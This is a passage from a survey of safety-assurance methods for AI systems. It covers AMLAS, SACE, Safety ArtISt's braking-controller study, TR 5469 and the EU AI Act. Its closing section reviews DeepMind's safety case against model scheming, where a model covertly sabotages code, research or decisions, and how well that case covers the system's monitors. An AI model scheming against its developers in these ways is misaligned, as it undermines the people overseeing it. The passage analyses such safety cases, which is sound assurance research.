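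SACE has a similar gap because its top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities end before deployment. Its seventh stage is still useful because it requires a plan for when the system leaves its intended operating conditions. Before deployment, a developer following that stage should consider hazards such as the flood that an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into. SACE does not cover investigating such an incident or deciding when the cars may return to service.

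AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and its feedback loops can take them back to any earlier stage. It gives no rule for deciding which old evidence is still valid, a question Zeller and colleagues also left open for driverless trains.

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully addressing systems that learn or adapt in operation. AMLAS-RL does not solve this problem, because its agent finishes learning before verification begins. Chen and colleagues also object that the evidence takes a lot of effort to produce, and the work on SMIRK supports this. AMLAS prescribes 34 inputs and outputs, and in a two-year project Borg and colleagues generated about 185 gigabytes of data for SMIRK, which brakes for one pedestrian in good weather. Much of that effort might be unavoidable with any thorough method, but a small company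 would find it hard to repeat after every update.

Better software could reduce the work of building and maintaining safety cases. According to *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023), an AMLAS Tool already provides the argument patterns, but no known tool helped data scientists produce the evidence in the software they use every day. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) notes that AMLAS does not cover automated support for building a safety case or maintaining it when the system changes, and proposes its own tool for this, the Evidential Tool Bus. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions an extension of SACE's verification stage.

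Neither AMLAS nor SACE has a stage for retirement. Developers could start from SACE's claim about the entire operational life, but they would have to write the rest of the argument themselves.

### Phases covered

The grades follow the same rules as in the earlier tables. The demonstrations come from SMIRK and the delivery vehicle, both of which exist only in simulation.

| Phase | AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | SACE |
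|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Named, as an input | Guided |
| Requirements and architecture | Demonstrated for requirements | Guided |
| Data | Demonstrated | Not covered; left to AMLAS |
| Model design and training | Demonstrated | Not covered; left to AMLAS |
| Verification and validation | Demonstrated | Guided |
| Integration and release | Demonstrated for SMIRK only | Named |
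| Operation, monitoring and change | Demonstrated for SMIRK's anomaly detector; updates only named | Guided for leaving the operating context only |
| Retirement | Not covered | Not covered |

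## Safety ArtISt: a seven-step method tried on a braking controller

AMLAS relies on another method for hazard analysis, and the York team had to adapt AMLAS for reinforcement learning. Safety ArtISt (Safety Artificial Intelligence Structure) is a single method that covers the work from hazard analysis to maintenance for many kinds of AI. In a 2022 review, Silva Neto and colleagues at the University of São Paulo found that existing methods often lacked practical guidance, suited only some kinds of AI or served a single domain. The São Paulo group developed Safety ArtISt to fill these gaps.

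*Design and assurance of safety-critical systems with artificial intelligence in FPGAs* (Silva Neto, Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes Safety ArtISt and applies it to a braking controller. The controller braked in 99.4 percent of the test cases that called for braking, but the team still judged it unsafe.

### The seven steps

| Step | Main work | Progress in the braking study |
|---|---|---|
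| 1. System specification | Analyse hazards, set safety integrity levels (SILs), outline the architecture, list candidate kinds of AI | Done |
| 2. Datasets | Select the data and analyse their quality | Done |
| 3. Preliminary design | Compare candidate models; choose tools and protection against hardware faults | Done |
| 4. Detailed design | Write the code, choose the models' settings, design logs for use in operation | Models built |
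| 5. Training and preliminary checks | Train the models; test them in normal and borderline conditions | Stopped here |
| 6. Detailed checks | Examine hardware faults, every AI component, all possible outputs and the overall failure rate | Only an early estimate of the failure rate |
| 7. Operation and maintenance | Monitor the logs; repeat the method after changes to the AI | Not reached |

In the first step, engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and give each safety function a SIL. They then use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to refine the analysis for each kind of AI they are considering. HAZOP is an established technique that applies guide words such as "late" or "more" to each part of a design to find ways it could go wrong. The team therefore has safety requirements for each kind of AI before it chooses one.

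The second step has ten activities. Engineers check where the data came from, whether simulated or borrowed data resemble the real application, and whether the software that processes the data is reliable. They look for missing values, check that borderline cases are represented, and calculate general statistics, which they update after any preprocessing. They then decide how to divide the data between design and testing, estimate the uncertainty in each variable, and add the results to the safety argument. The paper sets no minimum number of borderline cases, so each team has to justify its own minimum.

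In the third step, engineers split every AI component into a "base model" and an "instance". The base model is general code, such as code that can run any decision tree. The instance, in that case, is one particular tree with the settings and learned values for its task. Engineers can inspect the base model much like conventional software and reuse it elsewhere. Retraining changes only the instance. In aviation, DO-178C also reaches its limit at the boundary between base model and instance. However, a mistake in the base model affects every instance that uses it.

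Engineers do the checks that take less effort first. In step 5, they inspect only a sample of the components for protection against hardware faults, and in step 6 they inspect all of them. If they find a safety problem in either step, they can skip the remaining checks, trace the problem to the step where it arose, and start again from there. Suspiciously good test results also count as a problem, because the model may have fitted its training data too closely to work well on other data.

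Step 4 has additional activities for reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning, explainable AI and online learning. For online learning, engineers must also review the safety argument periodically while the system operates. Safety ArtISt therefore allows online learning, which aviation regulators exclude for now. But the paper doesn't answer the hard questions of how often to review the argument and how much the model may change between reviews.

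### A brake with three inputs

Silva Neto and colleagues present the controller as one for autonomous vehicles, but they took the vehicle's properties from São Paulo Metro trains. Every half second, the controller receives the distance to the next obstacle, the vehicle's speed and the deceleration its brakes can guarantee, then decides whether to brake. The vehicle moves in one direction on level ground, and a separate system, which the team assumed to be safe, supplies the guaranteed deceleration.

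The safety targets were SIL 4 for braking before a collision (fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour) and SIL 3 for not braking without cause (fewer than 10⁻⁷). The HAZOP covered 376 scenarios and produced 62 requirements, 27 of which apply whatever kind of AI the controller uses. One of the 27 requires the controller to enter a safe state if it fails to update its output within 500 milliseconds.

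Engineers can solve this braking problem with the equations of motion, which the team used to generate its data. The team combined distances from 0 to 2,000 metres, in steps of 10 metres, with speeds from 0 to 29 metres per second, in steps of 0.5, and five decelerations. This gave 57,286 plausible records. The team labelled each one with the correct decision and then added random sensor errors to the distance and speed. Braking was the correct decision in about 10 percent of the records. The team varied this share and the random errors to produce 19 datasets, seven for training and twelve for testing.

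In early comparisons, decision trees outperformed neural networks and two other kinds of model. The team limited the trees to ten levels so that people could follow their decisions, and grouped them into two "random forests" of three trees each. Each forest has one tree that brakes readily, one that brakes more sparingly and one in between.

Each forest is designed to run on its own field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. A third programmable chip averages the two forests' estimates of the probability that braking is necessary and applies the brakes if the average is at least 0.5.

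In the table, precision is the share of brake commands that were necessary, recall is the share of necessary brake commands that the controller gave, and specificity is the share of cases that didn't need braking in which it left the brakes off. In the borderline records, the sensor error is large enough to change the decision the equations would give.

| Model and test data | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
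|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, one test set | 90.4% | 99.4% | Not given |
| Forest 2, same test set | 94.2% | 98.8% | Not given |
| Both forests, average of three test sets | 92.6% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Both forests, borderline records only | 47.3% | 75.7% | 9.4% |

The team also extracted 790 decision rules, 329 from the first forest and 461 from the second, which together define the controller's behaviour. An invented example is "brake if the distance is below 300 metres and the speed is above 25 metres per second". Because there are only three inputs, each rule covers a simple block of conditions. Engineers could find every error by comparing all the blocks with the equations of motion, instead of relying on samples. This kind of analysis is part of step 6 of Safety ArtISt, which the study did not reach.

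Moving the forests from software to a chip introduced new errors. The chip stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits, and the team used 12 for the whole-number part. With six more digits for the fraction, the first forest gave a different answer from the software version on 44 of the 57,286 records. The differences fell to 19 with eight fraction digits, five with ten, and none with 12, so the team chose 12. Testing only the software would have missed these errors. Agreement on one dataset does not prove that the two versions always agree, and the paper reports this comparison only for the first forest.

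The two separate chips in the hardware design give less protection than they appear to, because the forests share five of their seven code modules and a mistake in the shared code could make both forests fail at once. For the physical test, the team put the whole controller on a single FPGA and simulated communication faults. The results agreed with the simulations, but a test on one chip cannot show that two chips would fail independently.

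### From recall to a dangerous failure rate

Recall can't be compared directly with a SIL, because recall is a proportion of test records and a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour or per demand. To convert recall into a dangerous failure rate, engineers need to know how often the controller makes a decision, how many wrong decisions it takes to cause danger, and whether errors tend to occur together. The hourly scale applies to this controller because it makes 7,200 decisions an hour. On the per-demand scale, which is for functions that rarely act, a miss rate of 0.6 percent would be in the SIL 2 range if every emergency depended on a single decision.

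The failure rates that Silva Neto and colleagues publish fit the formula

λ = N(1 − r)ᵏ,

apart from one that appears to be misprinted by a factor of ten. Here N is the number of outputs per hour, and k is the number of wrong outputs that it takes to cause a dangerous failure. For missed braking, r is the recall, and for false braking it is the specificity.

If a single missed command is dangerous (k = 1), a miss rate of 0.64 percent gives 7,200 × 0.0064 = 46 dangerous failures an hour, over four billion times the SIL 4 limit. To meet that limit, the controller could miss at most one command in 720 billion. With k = 6, λ falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough for SIL 4.

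The team concluded that the controller would be safe only if the vehicle could tolerate at least six errors of each type per hour. In borderline conditions, the vehicle would have to tolerate 20 missed commands and 253 false ones. They considered this unacceptable because conventional train controllers meet their targets without this allowance.

The formula gives the rate at which six outputs in a row would be wrong if errors were independent. It does not describe six errors per hour. If a tenth of the outputs call for braking, as in the main test data, the controller would miss four or five braking commands an hour and give about 58 false ones. Six consecutive outputs take three seconds, in which a train at 29 metres per second covers 87 metres. Whether that distance is tolerable depends on the safety margin in the braking distance, which the formula leaves out.

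Errors are unlikely to be independent either. A decision tree always gives the same output for the same reading, and a slow train produces similar readings for several seconds, so an error can persist. Errors also cluster near the point where braking becomes necessary. Borderline records that require braking make up only about 0.2 percent of the test data but, judging from the published percentages, account for between two-thirds and nearly all of the missed commands. Many of these misses may be harmless, because half a second later a fast train is over 14 metres closer and the need to brake is clearer.

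The formula also gives an odd result if the controller makes decisions more often. The circuits need less than a microsecond per decision, so the controller could make ten times as many decisions an hour. For the same k, the calculated failure rate would rise tenfold, even though the controller would have more chances to correct a mistake before the train reached the obstacle.

A better calculation would treat each approach to an obstacle as one event and count the approaches in which the brakes come on too late. If, as an illustration, a train made 20 such approaches an hour, keeping failures below 10⁻⁸ an hour would require the chance of braking too late to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per approach. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about six billion simulated approaches without a failure. For a controller with three inputs, analysing the 790 rules directly would probably be easier.

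In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland support the general idea of converting classifier errors into a failure rate. They argue that an AI component's wrong decisions resemble random hardware failures, so engineers should allot part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures to these decisions. In the braking study, the AI's errors alone exceeded the limit, before counting any hardware failures.

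Braband and Schäbe also caution against simply counting classification errors, because some matter more than others. That objection applies to the São Paulo formula, which treats a command missed at 1,000 metres the same as one missed at 50. They consider it impractical to rely on experience in service instead of the analysis, because SIL 4 would require 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure.

To achieve a SIL, developers must both reach a sufficiently low failure rate and follow the development measures prescribed for that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* notes that the usual tables of software measures don't consider AI and that the standards provide no metric for how effective the measures are. Safety ArtISt has its own recommended practices for AI, but nobody has shown that following them produces a particular failure rate.

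### How much the braking study supports

The study's best evidence for the method is that Silva Neto and colleagues used it to reject their own design. The design had achieved recall and specificity above 99 percent, which many researchers would have reported as a success. Rejecting it was sound even though the formula is doubtful, because a controller needs positive evidence of safety before release, and the team did not have it. The results leave the controller's safety unproven but do not show that it is dangerous.

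The team also calls the method cost-effective because it revealed the problem before the expensive checks in step 6. That is plausible, but the paper gives no costs or working hours. The team could also have seen the problem in step 1, when the SIL 4 limit and the 7,200 outputs per hour were both available. Dividing the hourly limit by the number of outputs gives a limit of one miss in 720 billion. The team would then have known, before generating any data, that ordinary test sets could not provide the evidence and that the design needed either a conventional backup or a justified tolerance for errors.

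The comparison with conventional controllers is weaker than it looks, because the team did not run one on the same data. The borderline records are defined as those where applying the equations directly to the inaccurate readings gives the wrong decision. The forests got 75.7 percent of the borderline records that called for braking right, so they did better on these than the equations alone. But a real conventional controller would brake earlier to allow for measurement error, so the right comparison is with a controller that does this.

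Synthetic data gave the team a correct answer for every record, but the same generator produced the training and test data from the same grid of distances, speeds and decelerations. The tests therefore mainly show how well the controller copes with new sensor errors. They give little evidence about decelerations between the five chosen values, and none about slopes or a sensor that misses the obstacle. The 10 percent share of braking cases also comes from the grid, and the share may be quite different for a real train.

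The small models are another reason for caution. The team could extract readable rules from them, which developers could not do in the same way for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Their task was also easy, since the equations of motion already solve it. The study is a good exercise in following the method, but it does not test it on the kind of problem for which developers most need AI.

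Silva Neto and colleagues conclude from this case that AI may not be technically feasible for frequently used functions with demanding safety targets. They are right that the same error rate matters more when a function acts more often. But the broader conclusion doesn't follow, because they tested one design and used a formula that handles repeated decisions badly. They suggest adding a conventional safety envelope, which could change the result completely. For this brake, though, an envelope based on the equations of motion would provide nearly all of the protection, leaving little reason to use AI.

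The authors applied the method themselves, dividing the roles of designer, verifier and validator among them to keep the checks as independent as possible. A second team member reproduced the data generator's results in a spreadsheet, and they also published their code and data. These precautions make mistakes in the case study less likely, but only an outside team could show whether the instructions are clear to engineers who did not write them.

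### Later work on a heartbeat classifier

The group had applied Safety ArtISt to four case studies by August 2023, according to PCS/Poli-USP's *Análise Formal de Segurança Crítica (Safety) de Sistemas de Medicina Assistida* (2023), a call for a student research project. The studies cover control systems for autonomous transport, safety-critical programmable electronics and support for medical diagnosis. The medical study uses neural networks that Kozal and Ksieniewicz, who were not among the method's authors, had built to detect irregular heartbeats. The study lacked one mandatory activity, a formal description of all the outputs the networks can produce. Such a description is far harder to produce than one for a brake with three inputs, because each heartbeat is a series of up to 187 numbers.

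Santos (2024) attempted the missing analysis in an undergraduate thesis, *Análise Formal de Segurança Crítica (Safety) de Inteligência Artificial*, supervised by two of the method's authors. Santos planned to overapproximate the outputs of one network and check the result against medical rules, but the verification tool could not process the network. Santos instead searched for inputs that would make the network confuse irregular heartbeats with healthy ones.

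One early search produced a signal with rectangular peaks, unlike any real heartbeat. Santos then restricted each value to within one standard deviation of its average in the dataset, which produced a more realistic signal. Every search Santos ran found a confusing input, but PCS's *Análise Formal de Segurança Crítica (safety) de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), a summary of the project, describes several of the unsafe cases as unrealistic. The restriction does not fully solve this problem, because a signal can be impossible as a whole even when each of its values is normal. Such searches can reveal errors but cannot rule out others.

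Step 7 of Safety ArtISt makes monitoring especially important when engineers cannot complete the formal analysis. But for the heartbeat classifier, monitoring might reveal a missed irregular heartbeat only after a doctor had relied on the result. The method needs a clearer rule for when an incomplete analysis should prevent release.

The published applications all seem to come from the São Paulo group and its students. They include both transport and medicine, which supports the claim that the method can be used in more than one domain, but they don't test the method independently. Neither the braking study nor the thesis on heartbeats includes operation or maintenance.

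### Phases covered

The demonstrations below come from the braking controller, with vehicle data from rail. The thesis on heartbeats adds only part of verification in medicine.

| Phase | Depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Demonstrated | SIL targets and 376 scenarios |
| Requirements and architecture | Demonstrated | 62 requirements and a design with separate chips |
| Data | Demonstrated with synthetic data | 19 datasets, with analysis of borderline cases |
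| Model design and training | Demonstrated for decision trees | Comparison of models and two trained forests |
| Verification and validation | Demonstrated for preliminary checks only | The controller failed; detailed checks did not follow |
| Integration and release | Demonstrated for integration on one chip only | Comparison with the software version and a physical test; no release |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Named | Logs, periodic reviews and repetition of the method, without pass marks |
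| Retirement | Not covered | The last step is operation and maintenance |

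## Frameworks written for several industries

The São Paulo group tried Safety ArtISt in transport and medicine. Standards bodies and a European research project have written frameworks for a wider range of industries. The National Academies distinguish "horizontal" standards, which cover one technology wherever people use it, from "vertical" standards, which cover one domain. IEC 61508 is horizontal, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles is vertical.

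A framework that any industry may use has not necessarily worked in any of them. It can be widely applicable just because it leaves out whatever differs between industries. The instruction "find the hazards and control them" applies to both trains and insulin pumps, but it doesn't specify when either developer can stop testing. To show that a framework works in several industries, people have to apply it in each one, report what they had to change, and check the results against that industry's limits. The evidence is stronger if some of those people did not write the framework.

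### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* noted that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. Experts on AI and on IEC 61508 jointly wrote a first response, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring anyone to use them.

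One of the two ways TR 5469 classifies AI is by usage level, which describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function. The table applies the levels to a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The A1 variant comes from TR 5469, and the others are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Variant of the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network estimates distances from camera images, and the robot stops if something is too close |
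| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network tells technicians that a lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function with automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test scenes, and engineers choose among them |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the robot near people, so a conventional laser scanner has to stop it less often |
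| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network reads shelf labels on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how far existing safety standards can be met. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. Class II technology also needs methods from outside the standards, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

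One component can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is Class II or III. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers can fully analyse what it has learned. The São Paulo braking controller, with three inputs and 790 readable rules, might qualify once someone had checked every rule, but a network that finds pedestrians in camera images would not.

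At levels A1 to C, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements that depend on the usage level, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because engineers can apply them to the barrier that isolates the AI. Only at level D may a model keep learning while the system operates.

### Classifying the warehouse robot

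The robot's protective stop illustrates the classification. Its network turns camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software converts the map into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if it finds a safety violation. The usage level is A1 because the stop protects people and no person has to confirm it. The conventional parts follow existing standards, so only the network remains to be classified.

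TR 5469 approaches this through desirable properties, such as robustness and the ability to verify the network's performance. For each property, developers list the questions it raises, then look for methods and acceptance criteria. To verify the network, they must define a correct output, decide which range of inputs to test, and relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors. The example classifies the network as Class II because suitable methods exist for every property.

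This conclusion is too easy to reach, because one of the questions is how to determine when verification is complete, and the answers include "predetermined stopping criteria" with no number or way to derive one. If the stop had to meet SIL 2 on the hourly scale, it would need fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about five years for 100 robots working 16 hours a day. A team that considers this feasible, or has a good argument for needing less, would put the network in Class II, but a more sceptical team could put it in Class III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 excludes Class III software, so whether a company may use the network could depend on this judgement.

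### A hydrogen monitor at level C or D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the classification to AI that helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading. An independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. The paper therefore assigns the AI to level D, which permits model updates during operation.

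Level C seems a better fit. TR 5469 reserves level D for AI that has no effect on the safety function, and its example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Operators may ventilate the room before the shutdown system has to respond if they see a dangerous forecast, or wait if the forecast is falsely reassuring. The forecasts can influence operators in this way even if the independent design keeps the AI from disabling the shutdown. At level C, the models would have to stay fixed during operation, and Class II models would have to meet additional requirements.

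### Evidence for a Class II component

TR 5469 gives its most concrete guidance on data, drawing on a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology with measures for low, middle and high requirements. At the low level, developers need some data for each major risk factor. At the middle level, the data for particularly relevant factors should in principle include every pair of values, such as darkness with a reflective floor. At the high level, engineers decide for each risk whether to require every combination of three or more values.

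Twenty yes-or-no features have 760 pairs of values to cover and over a million complete combinations. Eight well-chosen scenes can include every pair, which makes pairwise coverage practical but also fairly weak. The fatal crash that Rueß and Burton describe involved four factors at once, so a dataset could include every pair, or even all 9,120 combinations of three values, and still omit that situation.

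TR 5469 also suggests making rare but severe events more common in the input data, so that their frequency matches their risk. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people the robot meets are standing and would get a bruise, while one is lying on the floor and would suffer an injury 99 times as severe. Each group accounts for half of the possible harm, so each should fill half of the test images. A network that misses everyone on the floor and nobody else would have an error rate of 1 percent on ordinary data but 50 percent on the adjusted data, which matches the share of the possible harm it fails to prevent. Engineers still have to convert the results back to real frequencies to compare them with a SIL.

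If developers cannot make a network reliable enough on its own, they can change the architecture around it. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three patterns for this from a draft of TR 5469. The first adds a conventional back-up, as in the simplex architecture, and the second adds a supervisor that enforces a safety envelope. The third, for systems with neither a back-up nor safe limits, uses voting among several models. Models trained on the same data may share a weakness, so the developers should use different teams, labelling rules, training data or sensors.

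For the operation phase, TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, a shift in the distribution of the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct answer even if the inputs look the same. For example, if a company fits faster motors to the robot, it has to stop at a greater distance from people. A monitor that compares new images with the training data would not detect this change, so engineers also have to review the model when other parts of the machine change.

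### TS 22440, the unfinished successor

ISO and IEC are turning the technical report into a technical specification, TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The second part will give guidance and the third will give examples. BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with details specific to machine learning. As with TR 5469, experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing it together.

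The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development. The new edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, relies on TS 22440 for Class II software. If TS 22440 is late, the new edition will allow this software only under requirements that are not yet final.

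### The lifecycle in VDE-AR-E 2842-61

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, publishes a six-part series of application rules for "autonomous/cognitive systems". The first part, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021), defines a reference lifecycle modelled on IEC 61508. After development, the lifecycle covers production, sales, operation, maintenance, repair and retirement. Its aim is trustworthiness, which includes intended behaviour and overall performance as well as safety.

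The second part covers management, and the third to fifth cover development at the solution, system and technology levels. For the warehouse robot, these levels might correspond to the robot working among people, its control system, and the network that estimates distances. The sixth part covers the time after release. The first, second and sixth parts date from 2021. The three development parts are newer, and VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) lists the technology part as valid and gives its release date as July 2025.

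VDE's treatment of management is a useful addition to the methods from York and São Paulo. It divides management into duties for the company, the project and the time after release. A project team often moves on to other work once its product is on sale, so a company needs to decide in advance who will investigate incidents and approve updates. This work can continue long after release, as Waymo's recalls show.

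fortiss, a German research institute, presented the reference lifecycle in a white paper as an answer to the lack of a generally accepted approach. The VDE series certainly covers more of the lifecycle by name than AMLAS or SACE. But its analogy with IEC 61508 mainly supports the claim that engineers in many industries will find it familiar. VDE itself presents certification as something the series could provide a basis for. Whether it helps them build safer systems has to be shown with products, and a medical device and a factory robot would need separate evidence.

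### AI-FSM and the SAFEXPLAIN demonstrators

Functional safety management is how a company plans its safety work, assigns responsibilities, and reviews and records the results. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that companies add to their existing procedures. It starts from the V-model and adds the steps that AI requires. This should make it easier to use in several industries, because a railway company and a carmaker can each keep their own procedures and add the same annex.

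The annex comes from an EU-funded research project that ran from 2022 to 2025. It was co-written by Perez-Cerrolaza, whose 2023 review had found no generally accepted method for developing AI-based safety-critical systems. The project planned to adapt the development process, the software architecture and the computing platform together, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

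The SAFEXPLAIN partners built a "core demo" in which AI influences a decision but does not make it alone. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the demo has a shared structure with replaceable blocks for functions such as inference, supervision and diagnostics. The partners set it up for road, rail and space.

| Part of the core demo | Between industries |
|---|---|
| Skeleton and general safety pattern | Carried over |
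| Limited role of the AI in the decision | Carried over |
| Blocks for inference, supervision and diagnostics | Replaceable to suit the scenario |

The most important change is probably what the supervisor does after it finds a problem. A train can usually brake to a halt, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a spacecraft close to another one may have to change course to avoid a collision. The same block could detect an unreliable output in each case, but engineers would need a separate hazard analysis to choose the response.

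HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls the three versions "toy examples". The examples show that engineers can reuse the structure, at least for systems in which AI has a limited role. They are weaker evidence that engineers can reuse it for a function like the warehouse robot's stop, which depends only on a network.

The project also had a larger case study in each industry. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SAFEXPLAIN* lists NavInfo as the partner for road vehicles, AIKO for space and Ikerlan for rail. AIKO reports that the partners validated their guidelines, libraries and tools in these studies. The published descriptions focus on how the systems are built and give no measurements for comparing the industries. The most useful figures would be the share of dangerous outputs that the supervisor caught in each industry, the number of false alarms,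 and the hours engineers spent adapting the blocks. The common skeleton would have little practical value if adapting it took nearly as long as starting again.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law that applies across industries, so a company cannot choose another framework instead. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to manage risk throughout the lifecycle. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

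Article 72 covers monitoring after release. The provider has to write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and use the findings to update its risk management. Providers generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. If a system does not comply with the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These duties cover a forced withdrawal, but not the planned retirement of a model that people have come to rely on.

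The Act's effect still depends on the industry. In the version adopted in 2024, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an independent body to assess. For medical devices and lifts, the Act's requirements apply directly, and manufacturers show that they meet them as part of the usual product assessment. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, but the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under the laws for those industries. EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI are an example.

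The Act is more permissive about online learning than TR 5469. Changes that a high-risk system undergoes through learning do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. Beyond this legal procedure, a provider whose system keeps learning at usage level A1 would still need a technical argument that each new state of the model is safe, and TR 5469 gives no method for making one.

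In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI in products. Pinsent Masons explains that the delay is meant to leave time for standards, tools and guidelines. This is reasonable because Article 9 requires the risk to be acceptable but sets no limit on errors such as missed pedestrians or misread X-rays.

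Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) stresses that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not the release of a specific system. A certificate can therefore show that a manufacturer has a procedure for assessing risks, but the manufacturer still needs evidence that a particular robot stops for people.

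### Phases covered

TR 5469 is the most detailed of these frameworks. Its car and robot examples do not count as demonstrations under the table's grading rules, which are the same as before, because they are classifications on paper without test results. VDE-AR-E 2842-61 names operation and retirement, and AI-FSM names the development phases of the V-model. The AI Act names risk management, testing and monitoring, but leaves the choice of techniques to others.

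| Phase | Depth in TR 5469 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Named | Uses the analysis in existing standards, adapted to AI |
| Requirements and architecture | Guided | Usage levels, technology classes and a process for deriving acceptance criteria |
| Data | Guided | Coverage of single values, pairs or larger combinations |
| Model design and training | Named | Techniques for robust training, without pass marks |
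| Verification and validation | Guided | Methods and criteria for which developers set the values |
| Integration and release | Named | A mapping between the AI lifecycle and IEC 61508 |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Named | Drift detection and planning for updates, without pass marks |
| Retirement | Named | The mapping links decommissioning to the disposal process for AI systems |

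## General-purpose AI models: safety cases without a fixed domain

The developers of the warehouse robot could classify its network because they knew what it was for. A general-purpose model has no single use. Companies sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and government offices, and the buyers add their own instructions, data and tools. The most capable of these models at any time are called frontier models.

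Methods that start from a defined system, its environment and its hazards are hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no fixed domain. Even AMLAS, which suits learned components in many industries, needs safety requirements that engineers have derived from a particular system. A wrong number from a model may kill a patient if it is a drug dose but do no harm if it is a film's release date, so nobody can rate the severity of the error without knowing the use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies the models' broad scope as a particular challenge. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, add that the complexity of general-purpose models can take them beyond the specific contexts for which engineers designed established methods.

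Some difficulties remain even when the use is known. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the prompts and tools around it. The supplier may also update the model without the buyer's control, which can make the buyer's evidence outdated.

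Sujan, McDermid and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a safety case should cover the whole system in its context, whether its AI is narrow or general-purpose. This requires a description of the whole system, which a developer of frontier models may not have written.

### An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm this way when deployed inside the company.

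*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) assesses the case by the standards of safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some documents they found missing may exist inside the company.

| Customary document | Purpose | What the reviewers found |
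|---|---|---|
| System definition | State what the case covers | No defined target system or boundary |
| Hazard log | Record hazards, causes, consequences and severity | Three threats described in prose: sabotage of code, research and decisions |
| Quantitative risk targets | Limit the probability of harm | None |
| Criticality classification | Determine how rigorous the work must be | None |
| Verification and validation plan | Link each safety requirement to a test | Detailed tests, but no links to safety requirements |
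| Residual risk assessment | Estimate the risk left after all safeguards | None |

To fill the first gap, the reviewers drew up their own model of the system with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and review results, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind's evidence concerned only one component, the language model. The others can give the language model information and access it lacks on its own, so a conclusion about it may not apply to the whole system.

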